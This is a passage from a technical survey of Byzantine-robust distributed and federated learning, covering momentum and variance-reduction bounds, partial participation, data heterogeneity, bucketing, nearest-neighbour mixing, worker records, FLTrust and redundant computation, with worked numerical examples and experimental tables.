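[ (Δ₀ + σ²)/√T + κσ² + κG² ] / (1 − κB²)

and with momentum it is

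[ (Δ₀ + (1 + κ)σ²)/√T + κG² ] / (1 − κB²)

- Δ₀ is the gap between the loss at the start and the lowest possible loss. The term that contains it halves when training runs four times as long.
- κσ² is the error that liars can cause by hiding in the noise. It never shrinks without momentum, and it is absent from the second bound.
- κG² is the error that liars can cause by hiding among honest workers with different data. Momentum does not remove it, because these differences are the same in every round and do not average out.
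- B measures how far the honest workers' differences grow with the gradient itself. Their average squared deviation may be up to G² plus B² times the squared gradient. The bound requires κB² to be below 1, so the more the data differ in this way, the more accurate the rule has to be.

If κ = 0.5, σ² = 4, G² = 1 and B = 0, the error that remains after very long training is 2.5 without momentum and 0.5 with it, again ignoring constants.

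The noise term disappears only because the analysis sets β closer to 1 when more rounds are planned. A fixed β of 0.9 would reduce the term but not eliminate it.

Ruan and colleagues also prove that these remaining errors are unavoidable if κ is all one knows about the rule. They construct a rule that errs by as much as κ allows, always in a harmful direction, so that training settles at the wrong model. The resulting error matches κG²/(1 − κB²) with or without momentum, and κσ²/(1 − κB²) without it. An actual rule such as the trimmed mean may still do better. The limit that Karimireddy and colleagues proved grows with f/N and is often smaller, but it applies to every rule that doesn't track workers.

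Their experiments separate the two sources of error. First, 17 honest workers trained a digit classifier with no attack. When workers had similar data and used one image per gradient, robust rules without momentum did much worse than plain averaging, and momentum closed most of the gap. When workers had very different data and used 64 images per gradient, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules fell short of plain averaging with or without it. With 4 Byzantine workers, very different data and one image per gradient, momentum helped under all three attacks tested but did not close the gap.

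### Variance reduction and Nesterov momentum

Variance reduction is another way to remove noise. A worker computes the gradient on the same examples at both the old model and the new one, and uses the difference to update its running estimate. Suppose the true gradient falls from 1.0 to 0.8 and the chosen examples make both measurements 0.3 too high. The worker measures 1.3 and 1.1, and the difference of −0.2 is exactly right. The method corrects for the outdated gradients in ordinary momentum but requires two gradient computations per round.

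Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with this correction the bound on the squared gradient falls in proportion to T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2). Reducing the bound tenfold then takes about 32 times as many rounds instead of 100 times as many. They do not report experiments with the correction.

The Byz-VR-MARINA methods combine variance reduction with robust aggregation, and occasionally have clients compute a more accurate gradient, which takes more computation, as a fresh starting point. Malinovskii (2026) proves in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* that one version, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, works even when only some clients take part in each round. This version clips gradient differences, which should be small for honest clients if the model has barely changed.

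Experiments with it have been less encouraging. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) tested a version with added momentum by training a digit classifier with 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine. It continued to work under attack, but matched their own method only when they chose the clipping radius carefully. In a separate test without Byzantine clients, it had the lowest accuracy of the four methods compared. These results are weak evidence of how well the original performs, because the researchers modified it and were comparing it with their own method.

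Xu and colleagues leave the workers unchanged and have the server apply momentum to the result of the robust rule. They use Nesterov's form, which gives the newest gradient more weight than ordinary momentum does. Workers don't have to store anything between rounds, which suits devices that take part only occasionally.

The experiments show large gains in speed. In one, 500 workers trained a digit classifier using Krum, and 150 Byzantine workers sent the honest average with its sign reversed. With the method, each worker had to upload 18.8 MB before the model reached 78% accuracy, compared with 75.3 MB without momentum and 103.6 MB with momentum at the workers. On CIFAR-10, with 8 of 40 workers Byzantine and the same attack, the method required 62.9 GB, compared with 175.6 GB without momentum and 89.1 GB with momentum at the workers. In classifying the sentiment of tweets, with 8 of 20 workers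 Byzantine, the method reached 76.9% accuracy, compared with about 73% for the best alternatives. Workers had similar data in all these tests.

However, server momentum does not solve the problem of hidden biases. The server stores only combined results, so it would take the same steps if workers swapped names between rounds. The limit on methods that don't track workers therefore still applies. Xu and colleagues likewise conclude that their momentum cannot lower the error floor set by the aggregation rule.

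### When only some clients take part

When a federated server contacts only a sample of its clients, the sample can contain a Byzantine majority even if the full group does not. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server picks 5 at random each round. At least 3 of the 5 are Byzantine in 5.3% of rounds, and the chance that this has happened at least once passes 50% by the 13th round. No robust rule can protect the model in such a round. In another 21% of rounds exactly 2 are Byzantine, which is too many for a trimmed mean set up to handle the expected number, 1.

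Larger samples make this much rarer. If the server picks 25 of the 100 clients, a Byzantine majority occurs in only about one round in 50,000, but each round then requires five times as much communication.

Otsuka and colleagues propose that the server store the latest momentum vector from every client. In each round the sampled clients send new vectors, and the server applies the robust rule to all N stored vectors, old and new. In the example, the server would always combine 100 vectors, 20 of them from Byzantine clients, so random sampling could never give those clients a majority. The method needs no extra communication, but the server has to store one vector per client, each as long as the model, which may be impractical with millions of phones. The server also needs access to each client's vector, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

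Old vectors are less accurate. If each client takes part with probability p = 0.05, the server hears from it only once every 20 rounds on average. Otsuka and colleagues prove that the squared gradient error remaining after long training is at most proportional to

(f/N) · G²/p

With p = 0.05, this is 20 times the value for full participation. The remaining error vanishes if all honest clients have the same data. The proof assumes an upper limit on the length of every client's gradient, which Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

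They also give a lower bound of the same form, (f/N) · G²/p, and state it for any algorithm. However, it can only apply if the server updates the model without waiting for everyone, because a server that kept the model fixed until every honest client had replied would return the error to its full-participation level. With 100 clients and p = 0.05, waiting for these replies would take about 100 rounds per step.

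Otsuka and colleagues ran tests with 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, in which each client took part in a given round with probability one half. Training that applied robust rules only to the sampled clients' messages broke down after about three passes through the data, with or without momentum. Delayed momentum remained stable and had the highest final accuracy under all six attacks. It also did better than ordinary momentum when there were no Byzantine clients, which surprised the researchers because they had expected that reusing old vectors might reduce accuracy. All these tests used handwritten digits and a small network, and with this participation rate the stored vectors were rarely more than a few rounds old.

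## When honest participants have different data

Suppose five workers, one of them Byzantine, send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. If the Byzantine worker sent the 10, the honest average is 0. If it sent one of the zeros, the honest messages are 0, 0, 0 and 10, which average 2.5. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, and any answer is wrong by at least 1.25 in one of the cases. The median returns 0, which is correct in the first case and wrong by 2.5 in the second.

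Momentum doesn't help here, because the unusual worker's data are the same in every round. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) points out that a "weird" update may be an attack, which the server should ignore, or may come from valuable specialised data, and that the server cannot tell which. The paper proves that for any algorithm there are problems on which the squared gradient stays above a constant times (f/N)·G², however long training runs. G² is the upper limit on the average squared deviation of the honest gradients.

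### Measuring how much honest participants differ

A fixed limit G² has to hold at every model, and some very simple problems have no such limit. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two honest workers and a single parameter x. The first worker's loss is x²/2, so its gradient is x. The second worker's loss is constant, so its gradient is 0. The average gradient is x/2, and each worker's gradient is |x|/2 away from it. The average squared deviation is x²/4, which grows without limit as x moves away from zero.

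Their analysis instead uses both of the constants G and B from the momentum bounds, in a condition called (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity. Honest workers satisfy it if, at every model x,

(1/H) · Σ_{i honest} ‖g_i(x) − ḡ(x)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ(x)‖²

Here g_i(x) is worker i's gradient over all its data, and ḡ(x) is the average of the honest workers' gradients.

- G measures the disagreement that remains where the average gradient is zero, which for convex losses is the best common model. If G is zero, every honest gradient vanishes there, so no honest worker would want to change the model.
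- B measures how fast the disagreement grows as the average gradient grows. In the two-worker example, G = 0 and B = 1, because x²/4 is exactly the square of the average gradient.

B is large when a parameter strongly affects a few workers' losses and barely affects the others'. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² = 2L/μ − 1 is always large enough, where L is the largest curvature of any honest worker's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. The formula can overstate the disagreement. In the two-worker example, it gives B² = 3, although 1 is enough.

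### Why an honest majority may not be enough

If a Byzantine worker joins the two honest ones and acts as if its loss were (x − 100)²/2, the server receives the gradients x, 0 and x − 100. These fit a loss minimized at x = 0, a constant loss, and a loss minimized at x = 100. The server cannot tell whether the first or the third worker is Byzantine, because the honest pair satisfies the condition with G = 0 and B = 1 in both cases. Any answer is at least 50 away from the honest workers' minimizer in one of the cases. The Byzantine worker can make this error arbitrarily large by replacing 100 with a larger number, so no algorithm can give a useful guarantee even though two of the three workers are honest.

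The same construction works for larger groups. Let f workers want one model, f workers want another, and the other N − 2f have no preference. One of the two opposed groups is Byzantine. Among the H honest workers, f then send the same gradient g and the rest send zero. Their average is (f/H)·g, and their average squared deviation is (N − 2f)/f times the squared length of that average. The condition therefore allows this situation whenever B² is at least (N − 2f)/f, which is the same as

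f/N ≥ 1/(2 + B²)

The breakdown point is therefore 1/2 for B = 0, 1/3 for B = 1 and 1/6 for B = 2. When B = 2, one liar among six workers is enough to reach the breakdown point, because four of the five honest workers have no preference and cannot help the fifth outvote the liar.

In their full proof, Allouah and colleagues give the indifferent workers a slight preference, which also produces a lower bound on the error when there are fewer liars. The loss that any algorithm can guarantee exceeds the minimum by at least

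(1/(8μ)) · f/(N − (2 + B²)f) · G²

The opening example meets this bound exactly. Suppose each of the five numbers is the parameter value that best fits one worker's data, and that worker's loss is half the squared distance from its number. Then μ = 1, B = 0 and G² = 18.75, and the bound is 0.78, which is the extra loss from an error of 1.25. A larger B raises the bound sharply near the breakdown point. With 3 liars among 20 workers, the middle factor rises from 0.21 at B = 0 to 1.5 at B = 2.

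Gradient descent with a robust rule can come close to these limits. As in the momentum bounds, κB² must be below 1. If a rule had the smallest conceivable κ, f/(N − 2f), this requirement would become f/N < 1/(2 + B²), and the breakdown point could be no lower than 1/(2 + B²). However, Allouah and colleagues know of no rule that reaches this κ, and existing rules have guarantees only up to a smaller Byzantine fraction.

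The paper tests the theory by training a simple digit classifier with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine Byzantine workers that reverse the sign of their gradients. All four robust rules it tried failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. This fits a breakdown point below one half, but it is weak evidence for the formula. Four rules failing under one attack doesn't show that every algorithm would fail, and the paper estimates G and B for this task only roughly.

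The lower bound on the error is zero when G is zero. Large neural networks can often fit all the workers' data at once. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach an exact solution despite Byzantine workers, if B² is small enough given the fraction of workers that are Byzantine. The honest gradients all shrink towards zero as training proceeds, so harmful messages become easier to detect.

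### Failures with no attacker, and with attackers who copy

Robust rules can do badly when workers hold different data, even if every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained another digit classifier on data in which each digit was rarer than the one before, this time with 20 honest workers holding different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but the coordinate-wise median reached only 80.4%. In this test, an accuracy below 90% meant the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. When workers hold similar data, computing each gradient from more images solves this problem. Here, more images only make each gradient a more accurate summary of that worker's own data, which still differs from the other workers' data.

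They also designed an attack, called mimic, in which every Byzantine worker copies the messages of one honest worker. No filter can remove the copies without also removing the original. The copied worker's data count several times, and a rule that looks for a typical message may repeatedly choose that worker's. With 5 of 25 workers Byzantine and different digits at each honest worker, Krum's accuracy fell to 37.3%, while plain averaging reached 92.7%.

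### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing to make the messages more alike before a robust rule combines them. In each round the server

1. shuffles the N messages at random,
2. divides them into buckets of s messages each,
3. averages the messages in each bucket,
4. applies the robust rule to these averages.

Suppose 20 honest workers send 11 ones and 9 minus ones. The average is 0.1, but the median and Krum both return 1, an error of 0.9. If the server first averages the messages in random pairs, many pairs contain a one and a minus one and average 0. The median of the ten averages is 0 in 98.5% of shuffles and 0.5 in the others, so the error usually falls to 0.1.

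Averaging messages in buckets of size s divides the variance of honest messages by s, but one Byzantine worker corrupts its whole bucket, so the Byzantine fraction can grow by a factor of s. With 4 Byzantine workers among 20, buckets of two leave ten averages, of which up to four are corrupted. Buckets of three would leave seven, and the four Byzantine workers could then control a majority.

The server can use larger buckets when liars are rarer. With 5 liars among 100 workers, buckets of nine produce 12 averages, of which at most 5 are false. A median can withstand that many. With no liars, the server could put everyone in one bucket and recover the plain average, which neither Krum nor the medians do on their own.

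The table shows accuracy in percent for the two tests above, with and without bucketing in pairs.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, pairs | Mimic | Mimic, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

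Pairing helped Krum and both medians in both tests. Centred clipping did well without pairing, and Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use, although the operator has to choose its clipping radius. Krum improved under the mimic attack even though its theoretical guarantee did not apply. With bucketing, that guarantee requires fewer than a quarter of the buckets to be corrupted, and here five adversarial participants could corrupt 5 of the 13.

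### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing relies on chance, and its guarantee holds only on average over the shuffles. Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing in *Fixing by Mixing* to remove the randomness. For each message, the server

1. finds the N − f nearest messages, counting the message itself,
2. replaces the message with their average.

It then applies a robust rule to the N new messages. In the example with 11 ones and 9 minus ones, suppose the server prepares for four liars. It replaces each 1 with the average of 11 ones and 5 minus ones, which is 0.375, and each −1 with the average of 9 minus ones and 7 ones, which is −0.125. The distance between the two groups falls from 2 to 0.5. The median is now 0.375, so its error is 0.275 instead of 0.9.

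Mixing brings the messages closer together because any two of the averages share at least N − 2f of their N − f messages. With 20 workers, 4 of them liars, any two averages share at least 12 of their 16 messages. With 100 workers and only one liar among them, they share at least 98 of 99. A liar's message can enter many of these averages, but only if it is close enough to the other messages to be among their neighbours.

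Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

8f/(N − f) · (κ + 1)

With one Byzantine worker among 100, this lowers the geometric median's limit from 4.1 to 0.41, but with 4 among 20, it raises the limit from 7.1 to 16.2. Because of the factor of 8, the formula gives an improvement for the geometric median only when fewer than about one worker in ten is Byzantine.

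In their experiments, mixing helped even far outside that range. The table shows results for the earlier digit test, with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, after adding bucketing and mixing. Each figure is again the lowest accuracy across five attacks.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
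| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

With every aggregation rule, mixing gave the highest worst-case accuracy across the attacks, and it made the choice of rule matter much less. It wasn't best against every attack, but the exceptions don't change the worst case. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the geometric median reached 92% accuracy alone and 81% with mixing. The figures are the highest accuracy at any point in training, averaged over five runs, so a model could have ended training with lower accuracy.

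Mixing is as slow as Krum, since the server has to compare every pair of messages. It also does not solve the opening problem, because it turns 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 into 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2.5, and the median is still 0.

### Limiting the most unusual honest participant

G² limits only the average squared deviation of honest gradients from their mean, so one honest worker's gradient may be much further from the mean than the rest. *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives with Uniform Gradient Heterogeneity* (Murata, Niwa and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that every honest gradient is within ζ of the honest average. Its method, Momentum Screening, keeps a worker's momentum vector if at least half of all the vectors lie within a distance τ of it, then averages the vectors it keeps. The server sets τ large enough to keep every honest worker's vector.

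A liar that passes must be within τ of at least half the workers, and therefore of at least one honest worker. It can then shift the average by at most a constant multiple of ζ/N, apart from noise. Together, f liars can shift it by at most a constant multiple of (f/N)·ζ, which gives a squared error proportional to (f/N)²·ζ². Murata and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

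The best possible error under a limit on the average deviation is proportional to (f/N)·G². Ignoring constants, the new result is therefore better when f/N is below (G/ζ)². In tests on several neural networks, ζ was roughly one to three times G. The new result is better for Byzantine fractions up to 25% if ζ is twice G, and up to 11% if ζ is three times G.

One very unusual worker can remove the new result's advantage. In an example from Murata and colleagues, 19 workers have random samples from all ten classes of a photo collection, and one worker has photos from a single class. If the 19 workers' gradients agreed exactly, ζ would be 4.4 times G, and the new result would be better only for Byzantine fractions below about 5%.

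The method doesn't require f, but it does require a good value for τ. In the opening example, a τ of 5 removes the 10 and gives an answer of 0, while a τ of 10 keeps it and gives 2. When the server sets τ, it is still deciding whether an honest worker could have sent 10.

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides the final error into a Byzantine part, which never vanishes however many gradients the workers compute, and an optimisation part, which shrinks as they compute more. The paper proves lower bounds on the Byzantine part and on the number of gradients needed to make the optimisation part as small as desired. Earlier methods fell well short of these bounds. Shi and colleagues match them up to logarithmic factors by combining Nesterov's acceleration with variance reduction, so better algorithms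 can save little more computation on the hardest problems.

### Learning how much weight each participant deserves

Even a server that removes every liar may be left with unbalanced data, because the remaining clients may hold many examples of some classes and few of others. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, therefore let the server learn a weight for each client along with the model. The weights add up to 1, none may exceed a cap, and at most s of them may be above zero. For each update of the model,

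1. the server sends out the current model, and the clients return their gradients,
2. the server takes a trial step using the current weights and sends out the trial model,
3. the clients return their losses and gradients at the trial model,
4. the server raises the weights of clients whose gradients agree with the weighted average and whose losses are low, sets all but the s largest weights to zero, and adjusts the rest to satisfy the limits,
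5. the server goes back to the current model and takes the real step with the new weights.

This takes two exchanges with the clients instead of one. In the experiments the weights settled quickly, so the server updated them only in the first 20 rounds. A client that behaves well for 20 rounds and then attacks would keep its weight, so Parsa and colleagues suggest refreshing the weights if late attacks are a concern.

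The tests of the method, FedLAW, used 200 clients, 10% to 40% of them malicious. To make the data differ between clients, 60% or 90% of each class's examples were sent to one group of clients and the rest were spread over the other groups. Every test was run five times. The table shows average accuracy in percent in the hardest setting, with 40% malicious clients and the 90% split. "Best other" is the most accurate of ten other robust methods.

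| Attack | Digits, FedLAW | Digits, best other | CIFAR-10, FedLAW | CIFAR-10, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 87.5 | 87.5 | 58.9 | 53.6 |
| Reversed gradients | 87.4 | 83.8 | 59.4 | 56.2 |
| Backdoor | 87.9 | 81.5 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Two attacks at once | 87.5 | 85.5 | 60.0 | 59.0 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 70.1 | 82.7 | 28.3 | 34.1 |

FedLAW matched or beat every competitor under four of the attacks, and no single competitor was as consistent across them. It did much worse against the attack that uses small, hidden biases, where plain averaging reached 84.2% on the digits, more than any of the defences. The comparison also leaves out nearest-neighbour mixing, the obvious competitor for data this varied.

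The server relies on losses that clients report, which a malicious client can falsify. Parsa and colleagues tested clients that reversed their gradients and claimed losses up to one standard deviation below the honest average. The malicious clients' average weight still fell almost to zero, after about 28 rounds instead of 22. They did not test larger lies, arguing that a simple check for outliers would catch them.

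### Who pays for robustness

When a robust rule discounts unusual messages, honest participants with unusual data bear most of the harm. Suppose the 10 in the opening example is true, and each worker's loss is again half the squared distance from its number. At the correct answer, 2.5, the unusual worker's loss is 28.1 and the other honest workers' losses are 3.1 each. If the server uses the median, the unusual worker's loss rises to 50 and the others' losses fall to zero. The average honest loss rises only from 9.4 to 12.5, so reporting only the average would hide most of the harm to the unusual worker and all of the benefit to the others.

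The digit experiment without attackers shows the same effect, since the median's 80.4% accuracy came from a model that had not learned most of the digits. That model would have been useless to people who mostly write the rare digits. In a federated system, the participants at risk might be phone users who write in a less common language, or a hospital whose patients differ from those elsewhere. The server needs these participants' data most because nobody else can supply it.

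Methods that learn client weights can also exclude honest clients. Parsa and colleagues counted a client as excluded when its weight fell below 0.0001. In one CIFAR-10 test with 20 malicious clients among 200, the server caught nearly all of them, but only 68% of the clients it excluded were malicious, which means about nine were honest. In the hardest CIFAR-10 setting with two attacks at once, it excluded about 13 of the 120 honest clients. Parsa and colleagues consider such mistakes less critical when most clients are honest. That is reasonable for overall accuracy, but it does not help the excluded clients. They do not report whether those clients had unusual data. Clients with unusual data may be more likely to be excluded, because the method favours clients with low losses, and a model trained mostly on other clients' data tends to have a high loss on theirs.

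Momentum Screening treats unusual honest workers better, since its theory requires all of them to pass the test. However, this hurts everyone, because a threshold τ large enough to accept the most unusual honest worker also lets adversarial workers send messages just as far from the rest.

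## Checking participants by their record, trusted data or repeated work

A server cannot always tell liars from honest workers by comparing the messages they send in a single round, but with more evidence it can sometimes exclude the liars altogether. It might keep a record of each worker over the whole run, hold some data that it trusts, or have several workers do the same calculation.

### Adding up each worker's errors

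In ByzantineSGD, which Alistarh and colleagues published in 2018, the server keeps a running sum of each worker's gradients. All honest workers draw their examples from the same source, so their sums should agree apart from noise. Suppose no honest gradient is further than V from the true one. Because noise partly cancels, an honest worker's errors typically add up to no more than about √k·V after k rounds, while a constant bias b adds up to k·b. After 10,000 rounds, honest errors typically total no more than about 100V, while a bias of 0.5V totals 5,000V.

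The server excludes a worker whose sum is too far from those of the majority. For a run of T rounds, the limit is

4V · √(T · ln(16NT/δ))

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 20 workers, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 1,770V. It is far above 100V because the server must not exclude any honest worker in any round. A worker with a bias of 0.5V reaches the limit after about 3,500 rounds. A worker with a bias of 0.1V never reaches it, but it shifts the average of 20 workers by only 0.005V. Good behaviour earns no extra allowance, so a worker that is honest for 9,000 rounds and then attacks faces the same limit.

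The harm from a false gradient also depends on where the model is at the time. Suppose a dishonest worker adds an error of +0.5 when a parameter is 1 above its starting value, and −0.5 when it is 3 above. These errors cancel in the first sum, so the server keeps a second one, in which it multiplies each gradient by the model's displacement from its starting point. There the errors contribute 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, and the total grows in magnitude if the worker repeats them. A third test uses only the current round and excludes any worker whose gradient is more than 4V from a central one, so no single message can do much damage.

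A worker that fails any test is out for good, and training continues with the rest. Alistarh and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the server never excludes an honest worker and the remaining liars do little harm. For convex losses and any Byzantine fraction below one half, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the lowest loss is roughly proportional to

(1/N + (f/N)²) / ε²

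If 10 of 100 workers are liars, the sum in brackets rises from 0.01 to 0.02, so training takes about twice as long. No algorithm can avoid the second term, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Records for neural networks

ByzantineSGD works badly on neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) found a simple attack that made it exclude most of the honest workers, diverge or settle on a very poor model. They proposed SafeguardSGD, which sums each worker's gradients over a short window and a long one, and restarts each sum when its window ends. In every round, the server finds a worker whose sum is within a threshold of more than half the others. It then excludes any worker whose sum is more than twice the threshold away from that worker's sum.

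The proof needs both windows. The short one ensures that the loss keeps falling while the gradient is large, and the long one keeps training from getting stuck at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction.

SafeguardSGD needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to (1/N + (f/N)²)/ε⁴ to shrink the gradient to length ε. Ten liars among 100 workers therefore double the number of rounds, but with worker momentum they multiply it by about 11. However, SafeguardSGD's guarantee assumes that the noise in honest workers' gradients never exceeds a fixed size, while the momentum result limits only its variance.

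Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. Training on the honest workers' gradients alone gave 91.7% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent under six attacks. They tested Krum with only three Byzantine workers because it cannot handle four out of ten.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Geometric median | Krum, 3 liars |
|---|---|---|---|
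| *A Little Is Enough* | 91.8 | 22.0 | 22.4 |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1 | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| False labels | 92.4 | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4 | 74.4 | 79.3 |
| Reversed gradients, scaled by 0.7 | 92.1 | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Reversed gradients, scaled by 0.6 | 89.3 | 23.1 | 28.7 |

The server caught all four liars under the first two attacks and none under the next two, which did no harm. Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the last attack to stay just below the thresholds, and the server missed it too. That attack lowered accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and by more on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes, where accuracy was 60%, compared with 66% to 69% under the first four attacks.

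The competing methods in these tests used only the current round's messages. We therefore cannot tell whether SafeguardSGD would beat a robust rule combined with worker momentum, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed at about the same time. SafeguardSGD also relied on extra information to set its thresholds, since the operator must first run the task on a machine known to be honest. That is easy in a data centre but harder when all the workers belong to strangers.

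### Wrongful exclusion and readmission

The server cannot tell from a sum of errors whether a worker is lying or is honest but has different data. In the example with 20 workers, an honest worker whose gradients differed from the others' by a steady 0.2V would exceed the limit after about 8,900 rounds, and the server would exclude it. Longer runs make this worse because the accumulated difference grows with T, while the limit grows only roughly with √T. Both guarantees therefore require honest workers to have the same data distribution.

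Under ByzantineSGD, an excluded worker can never return. This is a serious drawback when a fault is temporary, such as when a machine sends bad results for an hour and then recovers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore also tested a version of SafeguardSGD that readmits every worker at the end of each long window, which was six passes through the data in their experiments. The convergence proof still holds because it only requires adversarial workers to stay within the limits during each window.

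Readmission lets the server use the data on machines that have recovered. It also helps when liars swap identities with honest workers between windows, a tactic that would defeat a permanent record. However, known liars can attack after readmission until the server catches them again. In the experiments, accuracy remained high even under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*.

### Comparing updates with trusted data

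A server with a few examples of its own can check whether an update is useful without relying on what other participants send. Zeno, a 2019 method, does this by scoring gradients on a small sample of data. In the CIFAR-10 tests above, it reached 92% accuracy when adversarial participants used false labels, but only 22% when they reversed their gradients and 33% under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Allen-Zhu and colleagues suspect that the sample was too small to show reliably whether a gradient pointed the wrong way.

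Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, compare directions instead. The server collects a small, clean dataset, called the root dataset, typically of about 100 examples. In each round it trains the current model on this data, just as a client would, and obtains its own update g₀. It then

1. computes the cosine of the angle between each client's update gᵢ and g₀, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite,
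2. uses the cosine as the client's trust score, cᵢ, replacing negative values with zero,
3. rescales every update to the length of g₀,
4. averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

The combined update is

g = Σ cᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Suppose the server's own update is (1, 0) and six clients reply. Two honest clients send (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), three liars send (−5, 0), and a fourth liar sends (30, 40). The honest clients each get a trust score of 0.8. The first three liars score zero, so the server ignores their updates. The fourth scores 0.6, but the server shrinks its update to (0.6, 0.8). The combined update is about (0.75, 0.22), which points mostly in the right direction, while the plain average would be (2.8, 6.7).

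Four of the six clients in this example are liars, but the server doesn't need an honest majority because it compares each update with its own instead of looking for agreement among clients. Every update with nonzero weight has a positive component along the server's update, g₀, so the weighted average does too, and it can never be longer than g₀. Even a large majority of liars can't reverse the average relative to g₀, although they can tilt it by skewing their updates in the same direction.

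Cao and colleagues prove that, however many clients are malicious, the final model stays within a limited distance of the best one. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and that the clients' data and the root dataset come from the same distribution. The limit on this distance shrinks as the root dataset grows, but it grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is too loose to be informative with 100 root examples and a million parameters.

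The limit also does not improve with the number of honest clients, so the theorem does not show that the clients help. The experiments show that they do. On handwritten digits, FLTrust reached 95% accuracy, while a server that trained only on its own 100 examples reached 79%.

Most of the tests used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust reached 82% accuracy without an attack and at least 80% under every attack, including one that Cao and colleagues tailored to it, in which the attacker knew the server's own update. Plain averaging reached 84% without an attack. Under attack, the trimmed mean fell as low as 28% and the coordinate-wise median as low as 18%. Against the tailored attack, FLTrust stayed about as accurate as plain averaging without an attack, even when up to 60% of clients were malicious on CIFAR-10 and up to 40% on a task of recognising people's activities from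 phone sensors.

FLTrust also resisted a backdoor, an attack that trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a hidden mark. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 96% of marked images when the server used the trimmed mean or the median, and on 2% when it used FLTrust.

Cao and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. When the server kept negative scores instead of replacing them with zero, accuracy on the digits dropped to 72% even without an attack. When it didn't rescale the updates, the backdoor attack, which relies on greatly enlarged updates, reduced accuracy on ordinary digits to 6%.

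### When the trusted data are unrepresentative

Cao and colleagues tested biased root datasets by taking a growing share of the 100 examples from a single class. Both tasks have ten classes, so an unbiased share would be 10%. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Share from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, tailored attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
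| 10% | 95 | 94 | 82 | 80 |
| 20% | 95 | 93 | 82 | 80 |
| 40% | 94 | 92 | 82 | 73 |
| 60% | 92 | 87 | 79 | 32 |
| 80% | 89 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Moderate bias did little harm, but a strongly biased root dataset ruined the model even without attackers. With such a dataset, the server's own update mostly improves the model on one class, so honest clients with examples of the other classes get low scores. At 60% bias, the CIFAR-10 model still worked without an attack, so an operator who tested the system only under those conditions would not notice its weakness under attack.

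In FLTrust, how much influence unusual honest participants have depends on the choice of root data. Clients who write in a rare language can earn trust if the root dataset includes that language. Otherwise, their updates may be nearly at right angles to the server's, and they lose most of their influence.

The root dataset also has to be free of false examples. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons this dataset, which could happen if the operator collects it from the internet or employs a dishonest insider. They suggest having employees make the examples, as Google did when its staff typed on its keyboard to create next-word prediction data. This works for common tasks, but a company would find it harder to produce representative medical records.

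### Having several workers do the same calculation

If the operator holds the training data, it can give the same examples to several workers. Honest workers given the same model and examples should return the same gradient, so the server can check whether their answers are equal, not just similar. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses this to remove the effect of adversarial workers completely.

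With f liars, 2f + 1 workers must compute each gradient. At least f + 1 of them are honest, so the correct answer always has a majority. With only 2f copies, f liars could agree on a false gradient and tie with the f honest workers. Chen and colleagues prove that no encoding of the gradients can recover the exact answer with less work.

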